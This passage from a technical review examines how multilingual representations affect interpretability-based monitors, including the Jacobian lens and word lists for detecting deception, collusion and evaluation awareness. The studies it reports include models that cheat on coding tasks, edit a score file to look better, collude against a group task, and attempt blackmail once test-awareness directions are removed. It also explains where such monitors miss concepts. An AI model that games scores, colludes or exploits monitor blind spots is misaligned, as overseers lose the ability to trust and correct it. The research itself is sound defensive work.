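4. Remove the features that appear on several lists and measure how much the probes get worse.

The lists overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the accuracy of the Llama-3 probes to 61% on average, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small group of features accounts for most of the drop.

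The researchers also raised or lowered individual features while the model translated. This often changed the intended property, such as turning a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and seldom disturbed other properties. But it did not always work, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. A feature can therefore be useful for detecting a property even if the model hardly uses it when writing.

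Grammar is a favourable case because languages mark it often and regularly. For toxic content, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports overlapping features that are most common in the middle layers and between related languages, and much less common between distant ones. Tests on features also have a blind spot. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation h only approximately, as ĥ, and Qian and Scherrer point out that no test on features can reach the remainder. They measure the quality of the rebuilt activation as:

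fidelity = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

If the error is 30% as long as the activation, fidelity is 0.7. An autoencoder trained mostly on English might leave more of a Thai concept in the error, so a builder should compute fidelity for each language. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mainly on English text and checked that it also worked on other languages.

These studies used models already trained on whatever data their developers chose. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models so they could vary the mix of languages. English made up between 20% and 90% of the data, with the rest split evenly between German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and one more model was trained without English. They analysed each model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that approximates what the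 model's layers compute. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it shows how features in one layer affect those in later layers.

For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each of the five languages, converted the counts into shares p, and calculated a multilingual score:

score = −Σ p · log p / log 5

A feature active only in German scores 0, one whose activity is split equally between German and French scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again in the late layers, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

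Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared middle layers follow from the architecture and do not require a dominant language. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) instead finds that sharing between English and Mandarin depends heavily on how a model was trained. It measures how far English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts, then subtracts the overlap between randomly paired sentences. A feature that responds to commas would get a high multilingual score from Harrasse and colleagues, but would add nothing here once the random overlap was subtracted. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual sentences and found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers, but their own models were very small, with at most 178 million parameters. It seems safe to expect some sharing in any multilingual model, but not to assume a particular amount for a particular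 pair of languages.

In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported that the features active for a text and for its translation overlap more as the text gets longer. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The increase might be an artefact of stray activations or of features that track position in a text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that representation might depend less on language.

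To find out, the two Anthropic researchers compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so length alone should not produce this difference. In unrelated English and French paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last ones. Both findings support the second explanation, that the model represents a text's meaning more specifically when it has more context. A monitor tested on whole paragraphs may therefore do worse on a one-line message in a language other than English.

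### When a language does not reach the shared concept

Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% of the questions in a reading test correctly in English, 69.3% in Italian, and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai. If the model's internal concepts were completely shared across languages, it would also answer correctly in Italian any question it answered correctly in English. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the middle layers account for such gaps.

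The researchers first defined an alignment index for individual questions. Suppose a story about a cat can end with "Meow" or "Woof", and both versions exist in English and French. The index is 1 if each English version is more similar to its own French translation than to the French version with the other ending, and 0 otherwise. They compared questions the model got right in both languages with questions it got right only in English. Using this index and two variants, alignment was higher for the first group in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8.

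Patching gave stronger evidence. Ravisankar and colleagues took 148 questions that the model had answered correctly in English and wrongly in Italian, and copied English activations into the Italian runs. The English activation might encode only the answer letter, so as a control they also copied activations from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. At layer 14 and the second-to-last position, the matching English activation corrected 68.9% of the answers. For 41.2% of the questions, the matching activation corrected the answer and the control did not.

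In these cases the later layers could use the English representation even within an Italian prompt, but the Italian text had not produced an equivalent one. A monitor that reads the middle layers also depends on the text producing a suitable representation, so it could miss a concept in an Italian text that it would detect in the English version.

In the opposite failure, a model understands a word but doesn't translate it correctly into the target language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, gave Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 words to translate from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). They read the earlier layers with the logit lens and counted a word as understood if any of those layers gave a correct translation in any language except the source. They then calculated the share of wrong final answers for which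 the model had understood the word.

For Llama this share averaged 59.4%, and it exceeded half in 78% of the language pairs. From Spanish into Marathi it reached 91.1%, so the model usually had the right concept in a form that the lens could read but then failed to write the Marathi word. For Aya the share exceeded half in 65% of the pairs. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because an earlier layer could succeed in any of about 35 languages while the final answer had to be right in one. The lens readings are also correlational, so they do not prove that the model would have written the right word with better last layers.

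Only 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya were in English. A monitor that checked the top reading at a single layer against an English word list would have missed more than half of them.

Both failures can occur in one model, as they did in Aya with Telugu. On average, the right concept appeared at some earlier layer for 84.6% of words with Spanish input, but only 25.3% with Telugu input. Most Telugu words never produced a recognisable concept, so the last layers had little to translate. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that tokenization is one cause of trouble with input. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the early layers had to reassemble before they could represent any meaning.

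### Consequences for a monitor

Whether reading activations helps depends on whether the model fails to understand the request or only fails to write the answer well. In the second case, as with Spanish-to-Marathi translation, a text filter receives a wrong or garbled word, but an internal monitor can still detect the concept. Detecting the concept does not show that the answer is harmful, since a user may be unable to do anything with garbled Marathi. It is more informative when the monitor is meant to detect what the model is representing, such as an intention to deceive, rather than what the user receives.

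If an input doesn't activate the shared concept, an internal monitor has nothing to detect, but the model may still be able to act on the request. The alignment index was only weakly related to correct answers, which suggests that a model can sometimes answer correctly even when its representation looks poorly aligned with English. It may also understand a request well enough to respond without representing the concept the monitor looks for.

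The averaging experiments cannot settle whether a given language reaches the shared concept, because a majority vote hides a weak member. If four languages carry BOOK clearly and Telugu does not, the average still works. Someone building a monitor should therefore patch from one language at a time, using concepts from the monitor's own subject:

- To test input, take the activation for the Telugu word for "fraud", copy it into a prompt that translates another word into English, and check whether the model writes "fraud" or a close synonym.
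- To test output, take the activation for the English word, copy it into a prompt that translates into Telugu, and have a Telugu speaker judge the answer.

The first of these tests is the most relevant to an input monitor, and the second is relevant to a filter on the model's answers. Each test needs a control with an unrelated concept. The patching should cover a range of layers, since a failure at layer 20 may only mean that the copying started too late. Single words are an easier case than real messages, so it would be useful to repeat the input test with sentences that describe a fraud without naming it.

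## Reading several languages from one activation with the Jacobian lens

Patching needs prompts with known answers, but a monitor has to work from a single ordinary run. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns one activation into a ranked list of tokens, which often includes words for the same concept in several languages. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

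### How the lens works

The J-lens replaces the layers between an activation and the output step with an estimate of what they usually do, whereas the logit lens skips those layers.

The estimate starts from a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. This change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position t and at every later position t′. For very small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final activation changes for a given change in each number of h. Gurnee and colleagues compute it on many prompts and take the average:

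J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. The readout is then:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

This is the logit lens formula with J added, and if J leaves h unchanged, the two lenses agree.

Averaging removes much of what is specific to one prompt and keeps what the activation generally makes the model more likely to write. The later positions matter because a model that has recognised a forged invoice may not write "forged" as its next word, or at all. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens on Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later positions.

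The lens also gives every token its own direction. If u is a token's row of U, its direction is v = Jᵀu, ignoring a fixed rescaling of each entry. The token's score is the dot product v · h divided by a positive number that is the same for all tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that this division does not affect the ranking. In effect, the lens is a collection of probes, one per token, that did not have to be trained on labelled examples. The tokens " fake" and 假 have separate directions, and one activation can score highly on both.

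Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few token directions, usually at most 25. The best such sum never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in activations, so most of what a model computes lies outside the J-space. The sum also gives a less repetitive list of concepts than the ranking does. Once the sum includes " fake", adding 假 may improve the fit very little, so the Chinese token may be left out. A monitor that searches for listed words should therefore use the ranking, where translations of one concept can appear side by side.

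### Layers and fitting texts

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Meaningful concepts appear from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and after that the lens mainly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues placed these boundaries using several measurements, including how sharply the scores peak and how long a token stays at the top across neighbouring positions. They do not know whether the early layers lack meaningful concepts or the lens fails to read them. When Nanda's team fitted a lens to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, the middle range was less clearly defined and looked like two or three overlapping bands.

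The standard lens is fitted on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, but it beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with only 10. In a Qwen model that also takes images, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that the geometry of the token directions looked much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. Nanda's team fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 processors. *J-Space* (2026) reports that the public lens for Google's Gemma 3 4B uses 616 passages from WikiText, a collection of English Wikipedia articles.

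These figures describe the overall quality of the lens, and a monitor for several languages also depends on which languages the fitting texts contain. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. The strength with which it transmits a direction v is a product:

strength = size of effect × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

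Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average effect of 10 and consistencies of 0.9 and 0.2 has a strength of 1.8, while one with an average effect of 4 and consistencies of 0.9 and 0.9 has a strength of 3.2. The lens therefore favours content such as the topic of a document, which affects the output similarly at many positions.

A concept's effect on the model's output could vary with the language of the context. For example, a shared concept FAKE might push the model towards " fake" in English contexts and towards 假 in Chinese ones. If 90% of the fitting texts are English and 10% are Chinese, the average effect is about 0.9 of a push towards " fake" and 0.1 of a push towards 假. English would then rank higher partly because of the texts used to fit the lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried other selections of text and found no meaningful improvement, but the order of languages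 could still depend on the selection. A builder who needs readouts in Thai can check whether it does by fitting a second lens on text that includes Thai and comparing the rankings.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, one of them multilingual. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was substantial on the multilingual prompts but modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens came last.

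The readouts differ on a prompt that asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens and the logit lens both showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the Chinese answer. Only the J-lens also showed the word "Chinese", one layer earlier. The tuned lens mostly showed the final answer, with "big" at lower ranks in some layers. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens in 2024 because of this problem. The J-lens does not have it, since researchers calculate the J-lens from the effects of tiny changes instead of training it to match the output. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that ability is of little use for monitoring.

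The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small outside Anthropic's tests. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on 125 prompts with Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. In the main band of layers, the J-lens found 25 correct answers that the model represented but did not give, and the logit lens found 21. The four extra answers ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so the logit lens would also have found them with a cutoff at the top 25 instead of the top 10. A longer list produces more false alarms, but a team that already runs a logit lens could try a longer list before switching to the J-lens.

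### Editing English to change a Chinese answer

The Chinese prompt above also served as a causal test. It asks for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and the model answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens shows the English tokens "big" and "bigger" beside the Chinese answer. To find out whether the English directions matter for that answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them for others:

1. Take the J-lens directions for "big" and "long" and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
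2. Find the amounts c of the two directions that together come closest to reproducing the activation h.
3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation as it was.

In symbols:

new h = h + V · (swapped c − c)

Suppose the activation contains 3.0 of "big" and 0.2 of "long". The swap subtracts 2.8 times the "big" direction and adds 2.8 times the "long" direction. Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged "bigger" for "longer", and the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

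The edited directions were selected using English tokens only, yet the later layers produced the correct Chinese word for the new concept. If the English tokens had merely accompanied the computation, editing their directions would have made no difference. So, on this prompt, the English directions pick out something the model uses to produce its Chinese answer.

A shared concept close to the English word, as Wendler and colleagues propose, would give the same result, so the experiment does not show that the model forms the English word first. The directions for "big" and 大 may also overlap, in which case the swap could work partly through the Chinese directions. For example, if both directions have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, subtracting 2.8 times the "big" direction lowers the score of 大 by 1.4. Adding the "long" direction may raise the score of 长 in the same way.

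Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar objection on two-step questions, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the final answer ("8"), so overlap with the answer's direction could not explain the result. The antonym example would be more convincing with the same comparison between "big" and 大, and with data on how often such swaps succeed on other Chinese prompts.

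Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcoder features, and the results suggest how a shared concept becomes a word in one language. Each feature has an input direction, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. For one feature, the input direction matched "water", "água", "eau", "вод" and "aigua", as well as common French words such as "avec" and "école". The output direction matched "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The feature seems to combine the concept of water with signs that the text is French, and to write the start of the French word. Similar features for "love" and "game" write "am" (for "amour") and "j" (for "jeu"). A monitor that reads layers after these features may find only the fragments, even if whole words were visible earlier.

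A word can also appear in the readout without the model needing it for the current task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both tasks. A monitor that uses the lens can therefore raise an alarm about a concept that has no effect on the current output, and a well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space altogether.

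### The replication on Qwen

Nanda received a draft of the paper before publication and, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and wrote new test questions suited to a weaker model. For comparison, they read and swapped the Chinese token for each intermediate concept.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
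| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | Doubtful, since swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says the two failures may come from his team's mistakes or from the model's weaker abilities. The failures still matter for monitoring, because planned rhymes and intermediate sums are among the clearest examples of content that a model holds without having written it. The multilingual result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the lens will find every unspoken concept in Qwen.

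The review is also cautious about why English ranks so high in Claude. A token's score depends on the length of its direction as well as on how closely the activation lines up with it:

v · h = length of v × length of h × cosine of the angle between them

If the activation has length 10, an English direction with length 1.2 and cosine 0.30 scores 3.6, while a Chinese direction with length 1.0 and cosine 0.33 scores 3.3. English ranks first even though the activation lies closer to the Chinese direction. Nanda suspects English tokens might have slightly longer vectors because they are more common. Ranking tokens by cosine alone would remove the effect of length. He also expects translations of a word to have similar vectors that differ mainly by a component for the language. If so, an activation close to one translation's vector could put other translations on the list too. On balance, he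 still thinks Claude represents things in English by default, but he suspects Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

Later studies support that expectation. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the lens for Qwen3-8B returned both English and Chinese words, so the researchers had to search for both. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) tested an audio model using only English recordings and prompts, and counted which language ranked first at 863,770 combinations of layer and position. English accounted for 52.6% of the readable words and Chinese for 38.5%. On a music clip, words for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

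The audio study also tested whether Chinese tokens rank high on all clips. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first on 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips, a ratio of 5. Chinese words for "bird" were 9 to 20 times as common on birdsong as on other clips. A token that ranked high only because its vector was long would have a ratio near 1. The Chinese word might still rise because its direction resembles that of the English word, so this control does not rule out Nanda's other concern. That would be harmless for a monitor as long as nobody counted "fake" and 假 in the same readout as two independent pieces of evidence.

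Translations in a readout also don't show what language the model thinks a user speaks. In one Anthropic audit, Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. An automated investigator using the J-lens found translations of general concepts at the start of the message, but nothing specific to Russian before the word "vodka". Another tool, which describes activations in sentences, had indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the beginning. The comparison used that tool's output as the reference answers, so the J-lens may have been right.

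### Chinese tokens on ambiguous English text

Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. While exploring the lens, Nanda's team noticed four that kept appearing on English text:

- 什么意思 ("what meaning")
- 是什么意思 ("what does it mean")
- 这句话 ("this sentence")
- 是何含义 (also "what does it mean")

The researchers first saw the Chinese tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", where ordinary prose starts to look like verse. The words "song" or "poem" appeared in the readout shortly afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much less prominent. The tokens also appeared in readouts from crossword clues, wordplay, unclear short sentences and gibberish, often at punctuation marks. They were much rarer on Wikipedia articles.

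To test whether these tokens play a causal role, the researchers subtracted the tokens' directions from the activations while the model responded to puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. They used two prompts of each kind and generated 50 responses per prompt. The model normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but with the directions subtracted it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each response showed recognition of the context, and counted only responses that were coherent and on topic. Recognition fell more with these directions subtracted than in the comparison runs.

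Nanda calls the results preliminary. His team chose prompts where the tokens were prominent and hand-picked the example responses. Subtracting the directions at a single position did not work, and removing them entirely had little effect. The tokens might only signal confusion or be a by-product of resolving an ambiguity. A strong enough intervention can also damage a model in ways that look like a specific effect. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens represent something real in Qwen.

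Even if these tokens have only a small causal role, they are a problem for word lists. An English list translated into Chinese would probably miss them, since nobody would think to include "what does it mean" without first reading unfiltered readouts from the model.

### What the vocabulary cannot name

Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations, but that the lens cannot show them because no single English token means "what does it mean". The lens has one direction for each token and no others. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive, the concept of blackmail appeared in the readout as "black", the first piece of the word. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot".

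What the lens shows therefore depends on which languages the tokenizer covers well. The comparison of lenses does not measure this problem, because Gurnee and colleagues chose single-token intermediates.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for words of several tokens. They compiled about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. Each passage stops just before the word would naturally appear. They then ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position:

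template for word w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for word w, and μ is the average over all words. Σ describes how activations vary over the passages, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of directions along which activations vary a lot regardless of the word. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. A word's score is the dot product of its template with an activation.

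On 126 questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens got sharply worse as the concept got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Templates also work for swapping concepts. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" this way changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the names did not.

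The Jacobian lens needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, shows some irrelevant words on many texts, and sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Someone also has to choose the words in advance. A second method, the oracle lens, avoids this by training a model to propose phrases whose directions together reproduce an activation. In the blackmail test, it produced phrases about exposing the executive's affair. It requires fine-tuning two additional models, and its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in activations on average, after a similar correction for directions that vary a lot.

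For a monitor with a fixed list of concepts, templates are the more practical choice, and a builder could make them for Russian or Thai words. The average μ then needs care. If an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, as the patching experiments suggest, the passages for the Russian word for "fake" give:

μ_w = z(FAKE) + z(Russian)

Subtracting an average over other Russian words would cancel the language part of the template and leave mainly the concept. If the average were over English words, z(Russian) − z(English) would remain, and the template might respond to any Russian text.

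## Building a monitor from a list of words

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and position it reads. The simplest monitor built on a lens raises an alarm when a token from a fixed list ranks high enough. A builder has to choose the tokens, the cutoff, and the layers and positions to read, and published lists differ in all three.

### Lists that researchers have used

The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's readout early in a test prompt about blackmail, which suggests that the model recognised the scenario was staged. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They looked at every token that reached the top 20 at some layer and position on six such prompts, and kept the 28 that unambiguously marked the situation as artificial. The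 list includes "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "dummy" and "mock". Nine entries are fragments, such as "hypoth", "artific" and "evalu", and all 28 are in Latin script.

The researchers used this list to intervene on the model rather than to monitor it. When they removed the 28 directions from the model's activations, the share of responses whose reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 responses to 13. So on these prompts, the list captured most of what led the model to say it was in a test. Tokens in other languages could still matter, because the directions for "fake" and 假 may overlap, in which case removing one partly removes the other.

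Their deception list did work as a detector. They applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, using copies saved at three stages of training: training on documents that describe ways to cheat, reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training. The baseline was an ordinary model. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants reached the top ten, totaled across the middle layers.

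When the researchers made each answer begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, the baseline had almost no hits and the other three copies had many. The count was already substantial after the documents alone, rose with reinforcement learning, and fell only partly with safety training. Whether the list works can depend on where the monitor reads. The count was lower when averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself, and prompts unrelated to coding gave no signal.

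A short list can also miss English words. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file to make a system look better, and the readout contained "manipulation" and "realistic", neither of which is a variant of the five words. The list would have worked in the prompt-injection audit of Claude Opus 4.5, though, where "fake" and "fraud" appeared beside the Chinese character for "fake". That audit shows that a concept can appear in Chinese during an English conversation, but not that an English list would have missed it.

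Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, included Chinese tokens in their list. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, as groups of four agents. In 50 runs, two of the four agents had private instructions to work together against the group's task. The researchers read each colluder's internal state just before it replied, then repeated the reading with honest instructions in place of the private ones.

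The researchers chose 48 words that were unusually common in the colluders' readouts and sorted them into three groups (misrepresentation, concealment and remorse). Ten of the words were Chinese, including 误导 ("mislead"), 欺骗 ("deceive") and 抱歉 ("sorry"). A word counted as present if it reached the top ten at any of 20 middle layers. They stripped spaces and ignored capitalization, so " Fake" and "fake" counted as the same word.

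| Words found | Colluders (of 100) | Same agents with honest instructions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Any group | 86 | 33 |
| Remorse | 51 | 3 |
| Concealment | 14 | 1 |

Of the 33 honest agents with a hit, at least 29 matched only words in the misrepresentation group, because the other two groups account for at most four. That group includes "wrong", "incorrect" and "bias", which an honest agent might well represent while checking someone's work. The remorse words alone find fewer colluders but raise far fewer false alarms, so it helps to keep the groups separate. The figure of 86 is probably too high for new cases, because the researchers chose the words from the same readouts they then counted.

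*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a multilingual list to compare how well different models recognise dangerous requests. The researchers included only token forms they had seen in readouts and fixed the list before the evaluation. They searched the top 100 tokens at the end of each prompt and compared 313 dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. This control is useful because a monitor that responds to any mention of danger would also flag the harmless requests.

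### Do longer lists work better?

A model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it, which leaves researchers without a label to test a monitor against. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created such a label in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested whether a monitor could predict the sign from earlier activations.

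Their lists for the Jacobian lens ranged from one token, " evaluation", to 46 words such as "exam", "benchmark", "score" and "fake". They also tried "fictional" and "simulation", which Gurnee and colleagues had used. For each list, they summed the probabilities of its tokens, took the logarithm, and averaged over layers 24 to 58 of 64. Some versions subtracted the same quantity for unrelated control words or for words about real use, such as "deployment" and "customer". These variations gave 22 ways of scoring an activation.

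The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the sign scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Prompts | "fictional" and "simulation", minus 100 control words | 46 evaluation words, minus 23 deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
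| Agent tasks with placeholders that hint at a test (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

These readings come from the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. The long list had the highest median of the 22 scores there, and no list of one to three tokens beat it. But this was also the best of 11 reading positions, so 0.717 somewhat overstates how well the list works. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that neither the lens nor the other methods they tried reliably detect unspoken evaluation awareness.

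The two lists differ in subject as well as length, so the result does not isolate the effect of length. With the system prompt used here, the model produced the section sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5% of the plainly harmful requests in HarmBench, so it was mainly recognising exam questions. "Exam" and "score" describe these questions better than "fictional" and "simulation", which describe a staged scenario. A list of 46 words about staged scenarios might have done no better than the pair.

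The pair had done much better in Anthropic's test on Claude Opus 4.6, with an AUC of 0.853. The labels in that test came from another interpretability tool, which describes activations in sentences. Both methods use the same activations, so their results could match because they share the same errors. The section sign is a more independent label because it is part of the model's answer, but the two tests also used different models and prompts.

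Every word on these lists is English, even though earlier studies found Chinese words in the readouts of other Qwen models. A simple way to measure whether Chinese tokens help would be to add 测试 ("test") and 考试 ("exam") and recompute the AUC.

### How much an English-only list misses

Only two of the lists described so far contain tokens from another language.

| List | Size | Languages | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
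| Evaluation awareness, Gurnee and colleagues | 28 tokens | English | Removed from activations |
| Deception, Gurnee and colleagues | 5 words and variants | English | Count in the top 10 |
| Collusion, Molinari and Bettineschi | 48 words | English and Chinese | Any word in the top 10 |
| Evaluation awareness, Donnelly and colleagues | 1 to 46 words or forms | English | Summed probability |
| Danger recognition, Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six groups | Multilingual | Count in the top 100 |

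None of these studies counted detections with and without the non-English tokens, and no direct measurement of the detections lost by using an English-only list has been found elsewhere, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

An English list should work when the middle layers favour English, as they do in many models trained mostly on English text. It may also work when words from several languages appear together. In one of the collusion runs, an agent defended a biased hiring system by questioning an audit that criticised it. At the word "significance" in the agent's reply, the readout contained 误导 ("mislead") and "misinterpret". At "qualifications", it contained 误导, "false" and "bias". An English list with these words would have matched at both positions, even in a Chinese model.

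Molinari and Bettineschi also scored a separate list of 18 English words, including "fraud", "covert" and "scheme", as a baseline for detecting runs with collusion. Its AUC was 0.984 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.853 on Qwen3-32B, 0.746 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.395 on GPT-OSS-20B. The list did worse on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, than on the two Chinese models, so its main weakness there must be something other than language. This baseline averages scores over all 18 words and all layers, so its results are not comparable with the 86 hits from the 48-word list.

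The examples in these studies are mostly in English, so they don't show what happens when a user writes in Thai, or when a model's middle layers favour a different language. In the audio model described earlier, Chinese words often ranked first although all the recordings and prompts were in English. A monitor that checked only the top token against an English list would have missed those readings. Translating the list would not help with concepts that appear only as fragments or have no single token in any language.

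*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* partly addresses the problem of fragments with a method called Concept Lens. The method gives the model the original text and a fragment such as "black", has it propose complete concepts such as "black hole", and scores each proposal against the activation. On 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models, the right concept was in the top ten 36.6% of the time when the fragments came from the J-lens and 54.5% when they came from another lens, the R-lens. The rate for the template lens was 21.7%. The alternative is a learned direction, which does not depend on the vocabulary.

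The quantity that a builder needs to measure is:

loss = cases caught only through non-English tokens / cases caught by the full list

Separate hit rates for each language are not enough to calculate the loss from removing the Chinese tokens. Suppose English tokens reach the cutoff in 60% of true cases and Chinese tokens in 50%. If the Chinese tokens reach it only in cases that the English tokens already catch, the full list catches 60% and the loss is zero. If the two sets of cases overlap as little as possible, the full list catches every case and the loss is 40%. Molinari and Bettineschi could measure this loss in their own data by deleting the ten Chinese words and counting how many of the 86 colluders the list still catches.

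### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model reads a forged news page, and the lens gives these probabilities at one layer and position:

| Rank | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 假 ("fake") | 0.12 |
| 2 | search | 0.09 |
| 3 | results | 0.08 |
| 4 | article | 0.06 |
| 5 | news | 0.05 |
| 6–8 | three unrelated tokens | 0.04 each |
| 9 | fake | 0.03 |
| 14 | false | 0.02 |
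| 17 | 虚假 ("false") | 0.01 |

An English list contains "fake" and "false", and a multilingual list contains all four tokens for the concept. The last row of the next table uses the rank-weighted count from *Silent Alarm*, in which a token at rank r adds 1 / log₂(r + 1). A token at rank 1 adds 1, and a token at rank 9 adds 0.30.

| Rule | English list | Multilingual list |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed token in the top 5 | No alarm | Alarm |
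| Any listed token in the top 10 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Summed probability of at least 0.10 | 0.05, no alarm | 0.18, alarm |
| Rank-weighted count | 0.56 | 1.80 |

A monitor that checks only the top five tokens against the English list misses the concept, even though the model represents it strongly enough to rank 假 first. Checking more tokens or adding words to the list would fix this, but either change would produce more false alarms.

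Summing probabilities works better when a concept is spread over many forms. If ten tokens for "fake" in different languages and spellings each have a probability of 0.015, none may reach the top five, but their sum of 0.15 passes the threshold.

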